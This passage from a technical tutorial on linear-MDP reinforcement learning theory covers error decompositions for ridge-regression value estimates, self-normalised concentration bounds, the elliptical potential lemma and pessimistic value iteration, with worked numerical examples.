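The next-step error is now averaged over the true transition probabilities, and the noise involves V̂ instead of V^π. Jin and colleagues reach this result by comparing the coefficient vectors ŵ and w^π. They take rewards to be deterministic, so only transition noise remains. Their proof leaves the regularisation term in two pieces, −λφᵀΛ⁻¹w^π and −λφᵀΛ⁻¹ ∫ (V̂ − V^π) dμ. The proof first applies P̄ to the next-step error, and the second piece is the remainder from replacing P̄ by P. The two pieces add up to the single term above because w = w^π + ∫ (V̂ − V^π) dμ.

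Applied to the worked example, the two splits give different terms with the same total.

| Term | Next-step error through P̂ | Next-step error through P |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step error | −0.035 | −0.065 |
| Noise | −0.045 | −0.0315 |
| Regularisation | −0.155 | −0.1385 |
| Total | −0.235 | −0.235 |

The columns differ by (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V^π), the learned model's error in averaging the next-step error, which is 0.03 here. Switching from P̂ to P reduces the next-step term by 0.03, adding 0.0135 to the noise term and 0.0165 to the regularisation term. A claim such as "most of the error is noise" therefore has meaning only for a specified split.

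### What each version gains and loses

The noise term is easier to control when it contains V^π rather than V̂. If the policy π does not depend on the data, neither does V^π. Compliance then guarantees that each ε_τ(V^π) has mean zero given the earlier trajectories and the current state and action, as standard concentration inequalities require. This guarantee does not extend to V̂, because the state s_{h+1}^τ is both the outcome of step h and the starting point for the data at step h+1, so an unusual set of next states can influence both V̂ and the noise. Jin and colleagues handle this by bounding the noise for every value function that their algorithm could produce. A later section examines the drawback of this approach.

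The drawback of using V^π is that the next-step error must pass through P̂, which can amplify it, as the previous section described. P̂ also may not preserve order. The true P does, so if V̂ ≥ V^π at every state, then P(V̂ − V^π) ≥ 0. Jin and colleagues use this property to prove that an optimistic algorithm never underestimates the optimal value. They work backward from the last step, showing that if V̂ is at least the optimal value at step h+1, the next-step term at step h is nonnegative and a large enough bonus offsets the other two terms.

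The same argument can fail with P̂. In the earlier mixture example, the learned model gave one state a probability of about −0.04. If V̂ exceeded V^π by 1 at that state and equalled it everywhere else, the model term would be about −0.04, so overestimating the next step would lower the current estimate. In the worked example, however, the weights are all positive and sum to 0.7, so P̂ shrinks the next-step errors.

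Tabular problems always behave this well, so in that setting the version with P̂ has a mean-zero noise term and no amplification. In *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2020) note this difference between their linear analysis and an earlier tabular one. With linear features, they had to modify the algorithm to keep the value estimates bounded.

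There is another reason to prefer the true P when the policy comes from the data. Using V^π in the noise term has an advantage only if π is fixed in advance, as it is for the optimal policy or a policy proposed before seeing the data. A policy the learner has just computed doesn't meet this condition, because its true value function depends on the dataset through the policy itself. When V̂ is in the noise term, the noise does not involve π, so a single bound covers comparisons with every policy. Jin and colleagues use the same bound for the optimal policy and for the one their algorithm follows.

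It is also possible to have V^π in the noise and P in the next-step term, by writing the discrepancy separately:

φᵀŵ − Q^π = P(V̂ − V^π) + Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V^π) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w^π + (P̂ − P)(V̂ − V^π).

In the example, the decomposition is −0.065 − 0.045 − 0.155 + 0.03 = −0.235. The last term still contains V̂, but it is a product of two errors and is small if V̂ is close to V^π. Methods that split V̂ into a fixed reference function and a small remainder use the same idea.

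### Randomised value iteration adds two terms

The algorithm that Zanette and colleagues study explores by perturbing its estimates at random instead of adding a bonus to them. At each step it draws a vector ξ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹, and uses ŵ + ξ in place of ŵ. They also allow the rewards and transitions to be only approximately linear. Let V̄ be the resulting next-step value function, let w now denote θ + ∫ V̄ dμ, and let D be the part of its backup that the linear approximation omits, D(s,a) = (BV̄)(s,a) − φ(s,a)ᵀw. The error then has five parts:

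φᵀ(ŵ + ξ) − Q^π(s,a) = (P(V̄ − V^π))(s,a) + Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V̄) + φᵀξ − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w + [Σ_τ c_τD(s^τ,a^τ) − D(s,a)].

The first, second and fourth terms match those in Jin and colleagues' decomposition. The new term φᵀξ, which Zanette and colleagues call pseudonoise, has standard deviation σ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}, so it is largest where there is the least data. The algorithm's designer chooses the distribution of this term, unlike that of the noise from the environment.

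The bracket is the misspecification error. The sum inside it is how much nonlinearity at the sampled pairs distorts the fit, and D(s,a) is what the linear approximation misses at the query. Zanette and colleagues' proof splits this error into more pieces and gives one of them, the nonlinear part of Q^π, the wrong sign. This does not affect their result, because they bound each piece by its absolute value.

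Zanette and colleagues carry the next-step error through P so that they can apply the split repeatedly along the optimal policy's path through the true environment. This turns the estimation error at the initial state into a sum over H steps. Setting regularisation and misspecification aside, the sum behaves like a random walk whose random steps come from the pseudonoise. The environment noise can bias the walk downward by at most a known amount, and they choose σ so that the walk's standard deviation matches this worst-case bias. The estimate is then at least the optimal value with probability at least 0.16 (the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1), which is high enough for the algorithm to keep exploring.

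The argument depends on the estimate being linear in ξ, and clipping would make it nonlinear. Instead of clipping, the algorithm uses the linear estimate for pairs whose elliptical norm is less than half of a threshold, interpolates between half the threshold and the threshold, and assigns the largest possible value above it. The five-part split therefore describes the algorithm's actual values only where the norm is less than half the threshold.

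### Splitting the transition probabilities themselves

The identities so far concern the expectation of a particular function, but some problems need the probabilities themselves. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies objectives that depend on how often a policy visits each state-action pair, such as visiting states as evenly as possible or matching an expert's visits. Its algorithm needs the learned probability of reaching each state to estimate these frequencies.

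Their estimator for linear MDPs is the regression on next-state indicators from the previous section, with λ = 1. It pools the transitions from all steps, because they assume that the transition law does not change within an episode. Let T be the d × |S| matrix whose columns are the true coefficient vectors μ(s'), and T̂ the matrix of ridge estimates. For each transition, let y_τ be the indicator vector of the observed next state minus the vector of true probabilities. The algebra of the one-step identity, with vectors in place of numbers, gives

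T̂ − T = Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τy_τᵀ − λΛ⁻¹T.

Lin and colleagues write this identity for bilinear MDPs, where the unknown matrix is the transition core. For linear MDPs, they directly give the corresponding bound, which has one part for noise and one for regularisation. Multiplying the identity by φᵀ on the left and a value function V on the right recovers the earlier expression for (P̂ − P)V.

In the worked example, the true coefficients for state g are (0.6, 0.5) and the estimates are (0.7, 0). The error (0.1, −0.5) is the sum of noise (0.16, −0.25) and regularisation (−0.06, −0.25). Averaging the two entries of each part gives −0.045 and −0.155, the noise and regularisation terms found earlier. The single e₂ transition did not reach g, so the second estimated coefficient is zero. For a state that never appears as a next state in the data, every estimated coefficient is zero. Lin and colleagues use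 this to store the model compactly, and point out that the zeros do not mean the state is unreachable.

The split of T̂ − T contains no value function, so a bound on T̂ − T holds for all value functions at once, including those that depend on the data. This seems to remove the difficulty with V̂, but the bound controls the sum of squared errors over all the entries of the matrix, weighted by Λ. The bound works well for the probability of a single next state, because y_τ has norm at most 2 however many states there are. For the expectation of a value function, errors can add up across states. Converting the bound with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality introduces the factor (Σ_{s'} V(s')²)^{1/2}, which can be as large as H√|S|.

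Lin and colleagues avoid this factor in two ways. First, they require each component of the objective's gradient to depend on the visit frequency of one state-action pair, so that an error in one component involves only one column of T̂. Second, they estimate the expected value of the next state by regressing V̂ directly on the features, as least-squares value iteration does, instead of computing it from T̂, although this makes V̂ part of the noise.

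## How large can the noise and regularisation terms be?

The noise and regularisation terms are easiest to bound for a value function V fixed before anyone sees the data. V^π meets this condition if π is chosen in advance. The learner's estimate V̂ depends on the data except at the last step of an episode, so it needs a covering argument and a larger bound.

With V in the regression targets and w = θ + ∫ V dμ, the one-step identity is

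φᵀŵ − (BV)(s,a) = Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V) − λφᵀΛ⁻¹w.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each term on the right by the elliptical norm ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} times a factor that is the same for every state-action pair.

### The regularisation term

Every eigenvalue of Λ is at least λ, so ‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ ‖w‖/√λ. Therefore

|λφᵀΛ⁻¹w| ≤ λ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}‖w‖_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ √λ‖w‖‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

This bound involves no probability. In a linear MDP ‖w‖ is at most H√d, which makes the regularisation term at most H√(λd)‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

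The bound on the regularisation term can be much larger than the term itself. At a tabular pair with N visits, the term is λ/(N+λ) times the true backup, so it falls as 1/N, while the bound falls only as 1/√N. The alternative bound λ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖‖w‖ is never larger than the first and falls as 1/N here. Most analyses use the looser bound because it is a multiple of the elliptical norm, as the noise bound is, so the two are easy to combine.

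### The noise term

Let S = Σ_τ φ^τε_τ(V). The noise term is φᵀΛ⁻¹S, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|Σ_τ c_τε_τ(V)| ≤ ‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹}.

The factor ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} measures overfitting. Ridge regression on the noise alone would reduce the penalised sum of squares by exactly ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹} compared with predicting zero everywhere.

We need a scale for the noise to bound this factor. A random variable ε is R-sub-Gaussian if E[exp(αε)] ≤ exp(α²R²/2) for every real number α. Such a variable has mean zero and variance at most R². Any mean-zero variable that lies in an interval of length 2R is R-sub-Gaussian. Here the targets lie between 0 and H, so R = H/2 is enough.

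Suppose first that the state-action pairs in the data are fixed in advance. The noise in different trajectories is then uncorrelated, so the mean of ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹} is at most R² Σ_τ ‖φ^τ‖²_{Λ⁻¹}. This sum has a simple form:

Σ_τ φ^τᵀΛ⁻¹φ^τ = tr(Λ⁻¹ Σ_τ φ^τφ^τᵀ) = tr(Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)) = d − λ tr(Λ⁻¹) ≤ d.

The root-mean-square size of ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} is therefore at most R√d, however many trajectories there are.

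The calculation fails if earlier outcomes influenced later actions, because Λ then depends on the noise. Suppose an experimenter tries a treatment once and repeats it only if the outcome is good. Every dataset with exactly one trial of the treatment then contains a bad outcome, so the noise does not have mean zero conditional on the number of trials.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that allows for this dependence. Let S_n and Λ_n be the versions of S and Λ computed from the first n trajectories, and let ξ now denote the permitted probability of failure. If each ε_τ is R-sub-Gaussian given the earlier trajectories and the current state and action, then with probability at least 1−ξ, for all n simultaneously,

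‖S_n‖²_{Λ_n⁻¹} ≤ R² [ log(det Λ_n/λ^d) + 2 log(1/ξ) ].

This is called the self-normalised inequality because Λ_n, which is used to measure the size of the sum S_n, comes from the same data as S_n. Jamieson, in *Linear MDPs and Online RL*, describes it as the linear analogue of Hoeffding's bound on an average.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compare their bound with a much looser one published by Dani, Hayes and Kakade in 2008. With two-dimensional feature vectors of length at most 1, 10,000 observations, R = λ = ‖w‖ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.0001, the older formula bounds the estimation error in the Λ-weighted norm by about 255. The newer one gives about 7, including the contribution from the ridge penalty.

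### Why adaptive data are allowed

The proof builds a random quantity whose mean never exceeds 1, and which would be very large if ‖S_n‖_{Λ_n⁻¹} were large. For any fixed vector x, let

M_n(x) = exp( Σ_{τ≤n} [ xᵀφ^τε_τ/R − (xᵀφ^τ)²/2 ] ).

M_n(x) is M_{n−1}(x) times one new factor from trajectory n. Given the earlier trajectories and the current state and action, φ^n is known and only ε_n is random. The sub-Gaussian condition with α = xᵀφ^n/R then implies that the new factor has mean at most 1. M_n(x) is therefore a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Since it starts at 1, its mean is at most 1 for every n.

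The exponent is largest at a value of x that depends on the noise, but the argument requires x to be fixed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get round this by averaging M_n(x) over x drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance λ⁻¹I. The average is still a supermartingale, and the integral has a closed form:

M̄_n = (λ^d/det Λ_n)^{1/2} exp( ‖S_n‖²_{Λ_n⁻¹}/(2R²) ).

A nonnegative variable with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/ξ with probability at most ξ, so M̄_n ≤ 1/ξ with probability at least 1 − ξ. Taking logarithms gives the inequality for a single n. Applying the same argument at the first n where the inequality fails extends it to every n, because the process stopped there still has mean at most 1.

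The proof does not require the feature vectors to be independent, or even random. The experimenter can choose φ^n using everything observed in earlier trajectories, as long as ε_n has mean zero given that choice. Compliance guarantees this for a fixed V. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, a related paper by the same authors, points out that several earlier analyses were wrong because they overlooked the dependence between actions and past noise.

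Online prediction offers another way to understand the log-determinant. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression*, consider a forecaster who predicts each ε_τ from φ^τ and the earlier data. Because the noise has mean zero, no forecaster can have a lower expected squared error than one who always predicts zero. When the noise lies between −1 and 1, a known algorithm has a total squared error within about d log(1+K/λ) of the best penalised linear fit in hindsight. The hindsight fit improves on predicting zero by exactly ‖S‖²_{Λ⁻¹}, so this quantity cannot be much larger than d log(1+K/λ).

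Chen and colleagues also show that the ridge penalty limits the noise term, as well as making the covariance invertible. Without the penalty, for any d ≥ 2, an adversary can choose features so that the expected value of ‖S‖² (now normalised by the unpenalised covariance) is almost K when each noise value is ±1, which is nearly the largest value possible. The adversary makes each new feature vector perpendicular to the accumulated noise, in the geometry set by the covariance, and large compared with the data so far. If no vector may be longer than 1, the early ones must be tiny, so a fixed λ prevents them from having much influence. With one feature, the expected value grows only as log K, even without the penalty.

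### The confidence multiplier and the ellipsoid

Adding the two bounds gives, with probability at least 1−ξ and for every state-action pair at once,

|φᵀŵ − (BV)(s,a)| ≤ β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹}, where β = R√( log(det Λ/λ^d) + 2 log(1/ξ) ) + √λ‖w‖.

‖w‖ is unknown, so the learner must use an upper bound such as H√d. To cover all H steps of an episode, it can replace ξ with ξ/H at each step.

Equivalently, w lies with probability at least 1−ξ in the ellipsoid

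{ v : ‖v − ŵ‖_Λ ≤ β }.

The ellipsoid is centred at ŵ. Its half-width along each eigenvector of Λ is β divided by the square root of the eigenvalue, so it is narrower in directions with more data. Over all v in the ellipsoid, the prediction φᵀv ranges from φᵀŵ − β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} to φᵀŵ + β‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹}. The lower end is the smallest backup consistent with the confidence set.

The two statements are equivalent because ‖ŵ − w‖_Λ is the largest value of |φᵀ(ŵ − w)|/‖φ‖_{Λ⁻¹} over all nonzero vectors φ. This is also why a single β is enough for an infinite state space. The probability statement concerns one vector, ŵ − w, and the bound at every state-action pair follows from it by algebra.

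Some simplified formulas for β should be used with care. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give R√(d log((1+K/λ)/ξ)) for the noise part when the features have length at most 1. This multiplies log(1/ξ) by d instead of 2, so the bound is looser than necessary when d is large, and it does not follow from their theorem when d = 1. Jamieson's formula for the ellipsoid omits the 2 log(1/ξ) term, but a bound that holds for every ξ must depend on ξ.

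### The elliptical potential lemma

The size of β depends on how fast det Λ can grow. Number the feature vectors φ_1, …, φ_K in the order they arrive, and let Λ_t = λI + Σ_{i≤t} φ_iφ_iᵀ, so that Λ_0 = λI and Λ_K = Λ. The elliptical potential lemma states that if every feature vector has length at most 1, then

Σ_t min(1, ‖φ_t‖²_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}) ≤ 2 log(det Λ/λ^d) ≤ 2d log(1 + K/(λd)).

The proof starts from the effect of one observation on the determinant. Let u = Λ_{t−1}^{−1/2}φ_t, so that Λ_t = Λ_{t−1}^{1/2}(I + uuᵀ)Λ_{t−1}^{1/2}. The matrix I + uuᵀ has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + ‖u‖², and its other eigenvalues are all 1. Hence

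det Λ_t = det Λ_{t−1} (1 + ‖φ_t‖²_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}).

Multiplying over t and taking logarithms gives an exact formula:

log(det Λ/λ^d) = Σ_t log(1 + ‖φ_t‖²_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}).

The lemma's left-hand inequality now follows from min(1,z) ≤ 2 log(1+z), which holds for every z ≥ 0. For the right-hand inequality, we apply the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means to the eigenvalues of Λ, whose product is det Λ and whose sum is tr Λ. This gives det Λ ≤ (tr Λ/d)^d, and tr Λ is at most λd + K.

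In the earlier worked example, if the nine e₁ transitions arrive before the single e₂ transition, the squared norms are 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/9 for the e₁ transitions and 1 for the e₂ transition. Their sum is 3.83, which is below the lemma's two upper limits, 2 log 20 = 5.99 and 4 log 6 = 7.17.

The lemma has two separate uses. One is to bound β. Substituting the limit on the log-determinant, with R = H/2 and ‖w‖ ≤ H√d, gives

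β ≤ (H/2)√( d log(1 + K/(λd)) + 2 log(1/ξ) ) + H√(λd).

For λ = 1, this is of order H√d, ignoring logarithms. With d = 10, H = 10, 10,000 trajectories and 90% confidence, β is at most about 75. An error bound of 1 on a value between 0 and 10 then requires about 5,600 effective samples in the direction of φ. The learner can also compute the log-determinant from its own data, which gives a smaller β if the data lie mostly in a few directions. For example, if every φ^τ is the same unit vector, the log-determinant is log(1+K/λ), which has no factor of d.

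The other use concerns learners that gather their own data. Before episode t, such a learner has the matrix Λ_{t−1}, and its confidence width at the pair it visits next is β‖φ_t‖_{Λ_{t−1}⁻¹}. For λ ≥ 1, every squared norm is at most 1. The lemma and Cauchy–Schwarz then limit the sum of the widths over K episodes to

β√( 2dK log(1 + K/(λd)) ).

The average width along the visited pairs therefore falls roughly as √(d/K). Jamieson explains that a d-dimensional space contains only about d effectively new directions, up to logarithmic factors, so the widths cannot stay large as the learner visits more pairs.

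An offline learner computes its error bound β‖φ(s,a)‖_{Λ⁻¹} separately at each state-action pair from the final matrix, so it does not need this sum. A small sum also would not guarantee accuracy at the pairs that matter. If all K transitions have features e₁ and λ = 1, the potential sum is at most 2 log(1+K), but the elliptical norm of e₂ is 1 for every K. The error along a policy's path depends on how well the data cover that path.

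The potential sum differs from Σ_τ ‖φ^τ‖²_{Λ⁻¹}, which uses the final matrix in every term and is at most d. In the example, the potential sum is 3.83, while the final-matrix sum is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The potential sum is larger because each term uses the matrix from before that term's vector was added.

### How loose are the bounds?

The worked example estimates the value at φ = (½,½), where the elliptical norm is √0.15 = 0.387. The next-step value V^π is either 0 or 1 and rewards are zero, so R = ½. At 90% confidence, the bound on ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} is ½√(log 20 + 2 log 10) = 1.38, which limits the noise term to 0.53. The true coefficients (0.6, 0.5) have length 0.78, which limits the regularisation term to 0.30. The actual size of the noise term was 0.045, and that of the regularisation term was 0.155.

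The combined width is 0.84. With V^π in the targets, the ridge estimate is 0.35, so the interval runs from −0.49 to 1.19. It contains every number between 0 and 1, including the true value of 0.55, so with ten transitions the bound gives no information. A learner that did not know ‖w‖, only that each coefficient is between 0 and 1, would have to use ‖w‖ ≤ √2, which raises the regularisation bound to 0.55 and widens the interval further.

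Part of the gap in the noise term is due to chance, because the contributions from e₁ and e₂ had opposite signs. A fairer comparison is with other 90% limits for the same term.

| Method | Limit on the noise term |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised inequality | 0.53 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for this one query, with state-action pairs fixed in advance | 0.36 |
| Gaussian approximation using the true variances | 0.24 |

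The difference between 0.24 and 0.36 arises because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every distribution with the same range. The rest of the gap arises because the self-normalised inequality holds for adaptive data and for every query at once, including the one whose features align most closely with the noise.

A bound that covers every query becomes looser as d grows. In a tabular problem with 100 state-action pairs and 99 visits to each, again with λ = 1 and 90% confidence, the 100-dimensional inequality bounds the noise term at each pair by 2.16R. Applying the one-dimensional inequality to each pair separately, with failure probability 0.001 each, gives 0.43R. The joint bound is five times wider because it also covers arbitrary linear combinations of the pairs, which are never queries in a tabular problem.

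The regularisation bound is loose for a similar reason. It covers the worst case, where w points in the least favourable direction and that direction has no data. The alternative bound λ‖Λ⁻¹φ‖‖w‖ gives 0.20 in the example, much closer to the actual value of 0.155.

### Choosing λ

Raising λ lowers both the elliptical norm and the log-determinant, so it reduces the noise bound. The regularisation bound grows because √λ‖w‖ rises faster than the elliptical norm falls, and it approaches ‖φ‖‖w‖ as λ becomes very large. For the worked example, the table compares both bounds with the root-mean-square error over fresh draws of the next states, using V^π in the targets.

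| λ | Noise bound | Regularisation bound | Total | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Of these values, λ = 1 gives the smallest actual error, but the total bound keeps falling as λ grows. It approaches 0.55, the bound for a learner that ignores the data and always predicts zero. Minimising the bound would therefore be a poor way to choose λ with so few transitions. With 100 times as many transitions in the same proportions, the total bound is 0.13 for λ = 0.1, 0.15 for λ = 1 and 0.21 for λ = 10. The choice of λ then matters less, and minimising the bound no longer leads to ignoring the data.

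When R is of order H and the only available limit on ‖w‖ is H√d, a constant λ makes the two parts of β similar in size, up to logarithmic factors. This is why λ = 1 is a common choice. If the learner has a tighter limit W on ‖w‖, a λ of order R²d/W² keeps them similar.

The learner must choose λ before seeing the data, because the proof averages over a Gaussian distribution with covariance λ⁻¹I. The learner can still compare several values by listing m candidates in advance and computing each bound with failure probability ξ/m. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1−ξ, so the learner may use the smallest. This adds 2 log m inside the square root.

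### Sharper inequalities

The factor log K in the 2011 inequality is unnecessary when the state-action pairs are fixed in advance. A 1994 inequality by Pinelis bounds the length of a sum of vector-valued noise terms using the sum of their squared maximum lengths. *Concentration Inequalities for Vector-Valued Martingales* (Juškevičius and Šileikis, 2026) sharpens it, giving a tail probability at most 2e³/9, or about 4.5, times that of a Gaussian variable. Since Σ_τ ‖φ^τ‖²_{Λ⁻¹} ≤ d, applying this result to Λ^{−1/2}φ^τε_τ bounds ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} by a multiple of √d that does not grow with K. The bound also holds for independent trajectories, because one can treat their states and actions at step h as fixed.

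The gain is mostly theoretical. In the worked example, the sharpened bound on ‖S‖_{Λ⁻¹} is 2.70, about twice the self-normalised bound of 1.38, because it uses the largest possible noise size, 1, instead of R = ½. With two features and 90% confidence, the worst-case self-normalised bound would exceed the sharpened bound only after more than 200 million transitions. The logarithm cannot be removed for adaptive data, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note.

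Chen and colleagues remove the ridge penalty from the inequality by assuming that each feature vector's distribution, given the earlier vectors, is not too concentrated. Their bound on ‖S‖² then grows roughly as √(dK) instead of d log K, so the older bound is smaller for large K. Their bound is useful when features have no known maximum length, but the usual scaling of a linear MDP already sets one.

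Inequalities that use the variance of the noise are more promising for value estimation, because the scale R depends only on the range of the targets, even if most next states have nearly the same value. If the next-step value is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is about 0.1, a fifth of R = ½. Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, proved a variance-based version with better constants and fewer logarithms than earlier attempts. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) gives another with no explicit dependence on d. These inequalities would barely tighten the bound in the worked example, because outcomes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 have nearly the largest variance that their range allows. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*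 (2025) extends the theory to noise that is not sub-Gaussian, which cannot occur when rewards and values are bounded.

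## How does a one-step error bound become a guarantee for a policy?

The confidence bound limits the error of one backup, but a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values favours overestimated actions at each of H steps. Jin, Yang and Wang address this by subtracting the error bound from the estimate before choosing an action. With high probability, the resulting policy's value is below the optimal value by at most twice the expected sum of the error bounds along the optimal policy's trajectory.

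Their argument needs only one property of the bound. Functions Γ_1, …, Γ_H form a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1−ξ,

|φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − (B_hV̂_{h+1})(s,a)| ≤ Γ_h(s,a)

for every state, action and step at once. In a linear MDP, Γ_h = β‖φ‖_{Λ_h⁻¹} has this property if β is large enough to allow for the dependence of V̂_{h+1} on the data, and the guarantee holds for any such β.

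### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), adds one subtraction to least-squares value iteration. It sets V̂_{H+1} = 0 and then repeats four operations for h = H, H−1, …, 1:

1. Regress the targets r_h^τ + V̂_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^τ) on the features to get ŵ_h.
2. Subtract the uncertainty: Q̄_h(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h − Γ_h(s,a).
3. Truncate Q̄_h to the range [0, H−h+1] to get Q̂_h.
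4. Act greedily: π̂_h picks the action with the largest Q̂_h(s,a), and V̂_h(s) is that largest value.

The recursion subtracts the penalty at each step, so a penalty at a later step also lowers the value estimates at earlier steps. An action that appears thousands of times in the data still gets a low value if it leads to states where every available action is poorly covered.

### Three sources of loss

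The suboptimality of the learned policy π̂ from an initial state s is V_1^{π\*}(s) − V_1^{π̂}(s), where π\* is the optimal policy. To split it, let

ι_h(s,a) = (B_hV̂_{h+1})(s,a) − Q̂_h(s,a).

This is the model evaluation error mentioned earlier, and it is positive where Q̂_h is too low. For any policy π, the Bellman equation Q_h^π = B_hV_{h+1}^π gives

Q_h^π − Q̂_h = ι_h + P_h(V_{h+1}^π − V̂_{h+1}).

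V_h^π averages Q_h^π over the actions of π, while V̂_h averages Q̂_h over the actions of π̂. Hence

V_h^π(s) − V̂_h(s) = Σ_a π_h(a|s)(Q_h^π − Q̂_h)(s,a) + Σ_a (π_h(a|s) − π̂_h(a|s))Q̂_h(s,a).

Substituting the previous equation and repeating the step until the end of the episode, where both values are zero, gives

V_1^π(s) − V̂_1(s) = Σ_h E_π[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π[ Σ_a (π_h − π̂_h)(a|s_h)Q̂_h(s_h,a) ].

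If π = π̂, the last sum vanishes. Subtracting the equation for π̂ from the equation for π\* yields the decomposition of Jin, Yang and Wang:

V_1^{π\*}(s) − V_1^{π̂}(s) =

−Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h]  (spurious correlation)

+ Σ_h E_π\*[ι_h]  (intrinsic uncertainty)

+ Σ_h E_π\*[ Σ_a (π\*_h − π̂_h)(a|s_h)Q̂_h(s_h,a) ]  (optimisation error).

This is an identity, so it holds for any dataset and any estimates Q̂_h, as long as V̂_h averages Q̂_h over the actions of π̂. Each expectation averages over the trajectories that its policy generates in the true environment, with the estimates held fixed.

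The optimisation error is never positive for a greedy policy, because no other policy has a higher average Q̂_h at any state. Intrinsic uncertainty measures the errors along the path of π\*, and π\* does not depend on the data. The spurious correlation term is harder to control, because π̂ and ι_h come from the same dataset and π̂ tends to visit states and actions where Q̂_h is too high.

### A lucky action in a bandit

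The problem arises even in a bandit, a decision process with one state and one step. Jin, Yang and Wang consider rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1, so an action's average reward over N trials has standard deviation 1/√N.

Suppose one action has an expected reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data. Twenty others have an expected reward of 0 and appear once each. Each action's average reward is an unbiased estimate, but the largest of the twenty single rewards is about 1.87 on average. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward chooses one of the bad actions in about 96% of datasets. More trials of the good action would hardly change this figure.

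Averaged over datasets, the intrinsic uncertainty is zero, the spurious correlation is about 1.84, and the optimisation error is about −0.87, so the average loss is just under 1. The spurious correlation is the average amount by which the learner overrates the action it picks.

With β = 3.04, the error bounds β/√N hold for all 21 actions simultaneously with 95% confidence. The penalty is then 0.30 for the good action and 3.04 for each of the others, and the pessimistic learner picks the good action in about 99.8% of datasets.

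### Why subtracting Γ is enough

Suppose the error bounds hold, which happens with probability at least 1−ξ. Then at every state, action and step,

0 ≤ ι_h(s,a) ≤ 2Γ_h(s,a).

Q̂_h remains at or below the backup B_hV̂_{h+1} even after truncation at zero. If Q̄_h is negative, Q̂_h is 0, which cannot exceed the backup because rewards and V̂_{h+1} are nonnegative. Otherwise, Q̂_h ≤ Q̄_h = φᵀŵ_h − Γ_h, which is at most B_hV̂_{h+1} because the ridge estimate φᵀŵ_h exceeds the backup by at most Γ_h.

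For the upper limit, Q̄_h ≤ B_hV̂_{h+1} ≤ H−h+1, so the cap at H−h+1 never lowers the estimate. Truncation can therefore only raise it, and

ι_h ≤ B_hV̂_{h+1} − φᵀŵ_h + Γ_h ≤ 2Γ_h.

The factor of 2 appears because the ridge estimate may already be Γ_h too low before PEVI subtracts another Γ_h.

Since ι_h ≥ 0, the spurious correlation term is at most zero. The optimisation error is too, so only intrinsic uncertainty remains:

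V_1^{π\*}(s) − V_1^{π̂}(s) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π\*[Γ_h(s_h,a_h)].

In the bandit, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.304 = 0.61. The loss can only be 0 or 1, so the learner picks the good action whenever the error bounds hold.

The same proof works with any other policy π in place of π\*. If the data cover the optimal policy poorly but a slightly worse policy well, PEVI is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the slightly worse one. Data from a fixed behaviour policy usually cover that policy well, so the learned policy should not be much worse than the behaviour policy.

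The learner cannot compute the bound on its loss, because π\* and the states it visits are unknown. But setting π = π̂ in the derivation gives V_1^{π̂}(s) − V̂_1(s) = Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] ≥ 0. Therefore V̂_1(s), which PEVI already computes, is a lower confidence bound on the true value of the policy it returns.

Without the subtraction, the same error bounds give only |ι_h| ≤ Γ_h, and the loss is at most

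Σ_h E_π\*[Γ_h] + Σ_h E_π̂[Γ_h].

An ordinary greedy learner thus also needs small uncertainty along its own path, which nobody knows before seeing the data, so the usual requirement is that the data cover every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* calls this all-policy coverage, as opposed to the single-policy coverage that suffices for pessimistic methods. If the data cover every policy equally well, the two bounds are about the same and pessimism has no clear advantage.

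### What the data must cover

In a linear MDP the guarantee becomes

V_1^{π\*}(s) − V_1^{π̂}(s) ≤ 2β Σ_h E_π\*‖φ(s_h,a_h)‖_{Λ_h⁻¹}.

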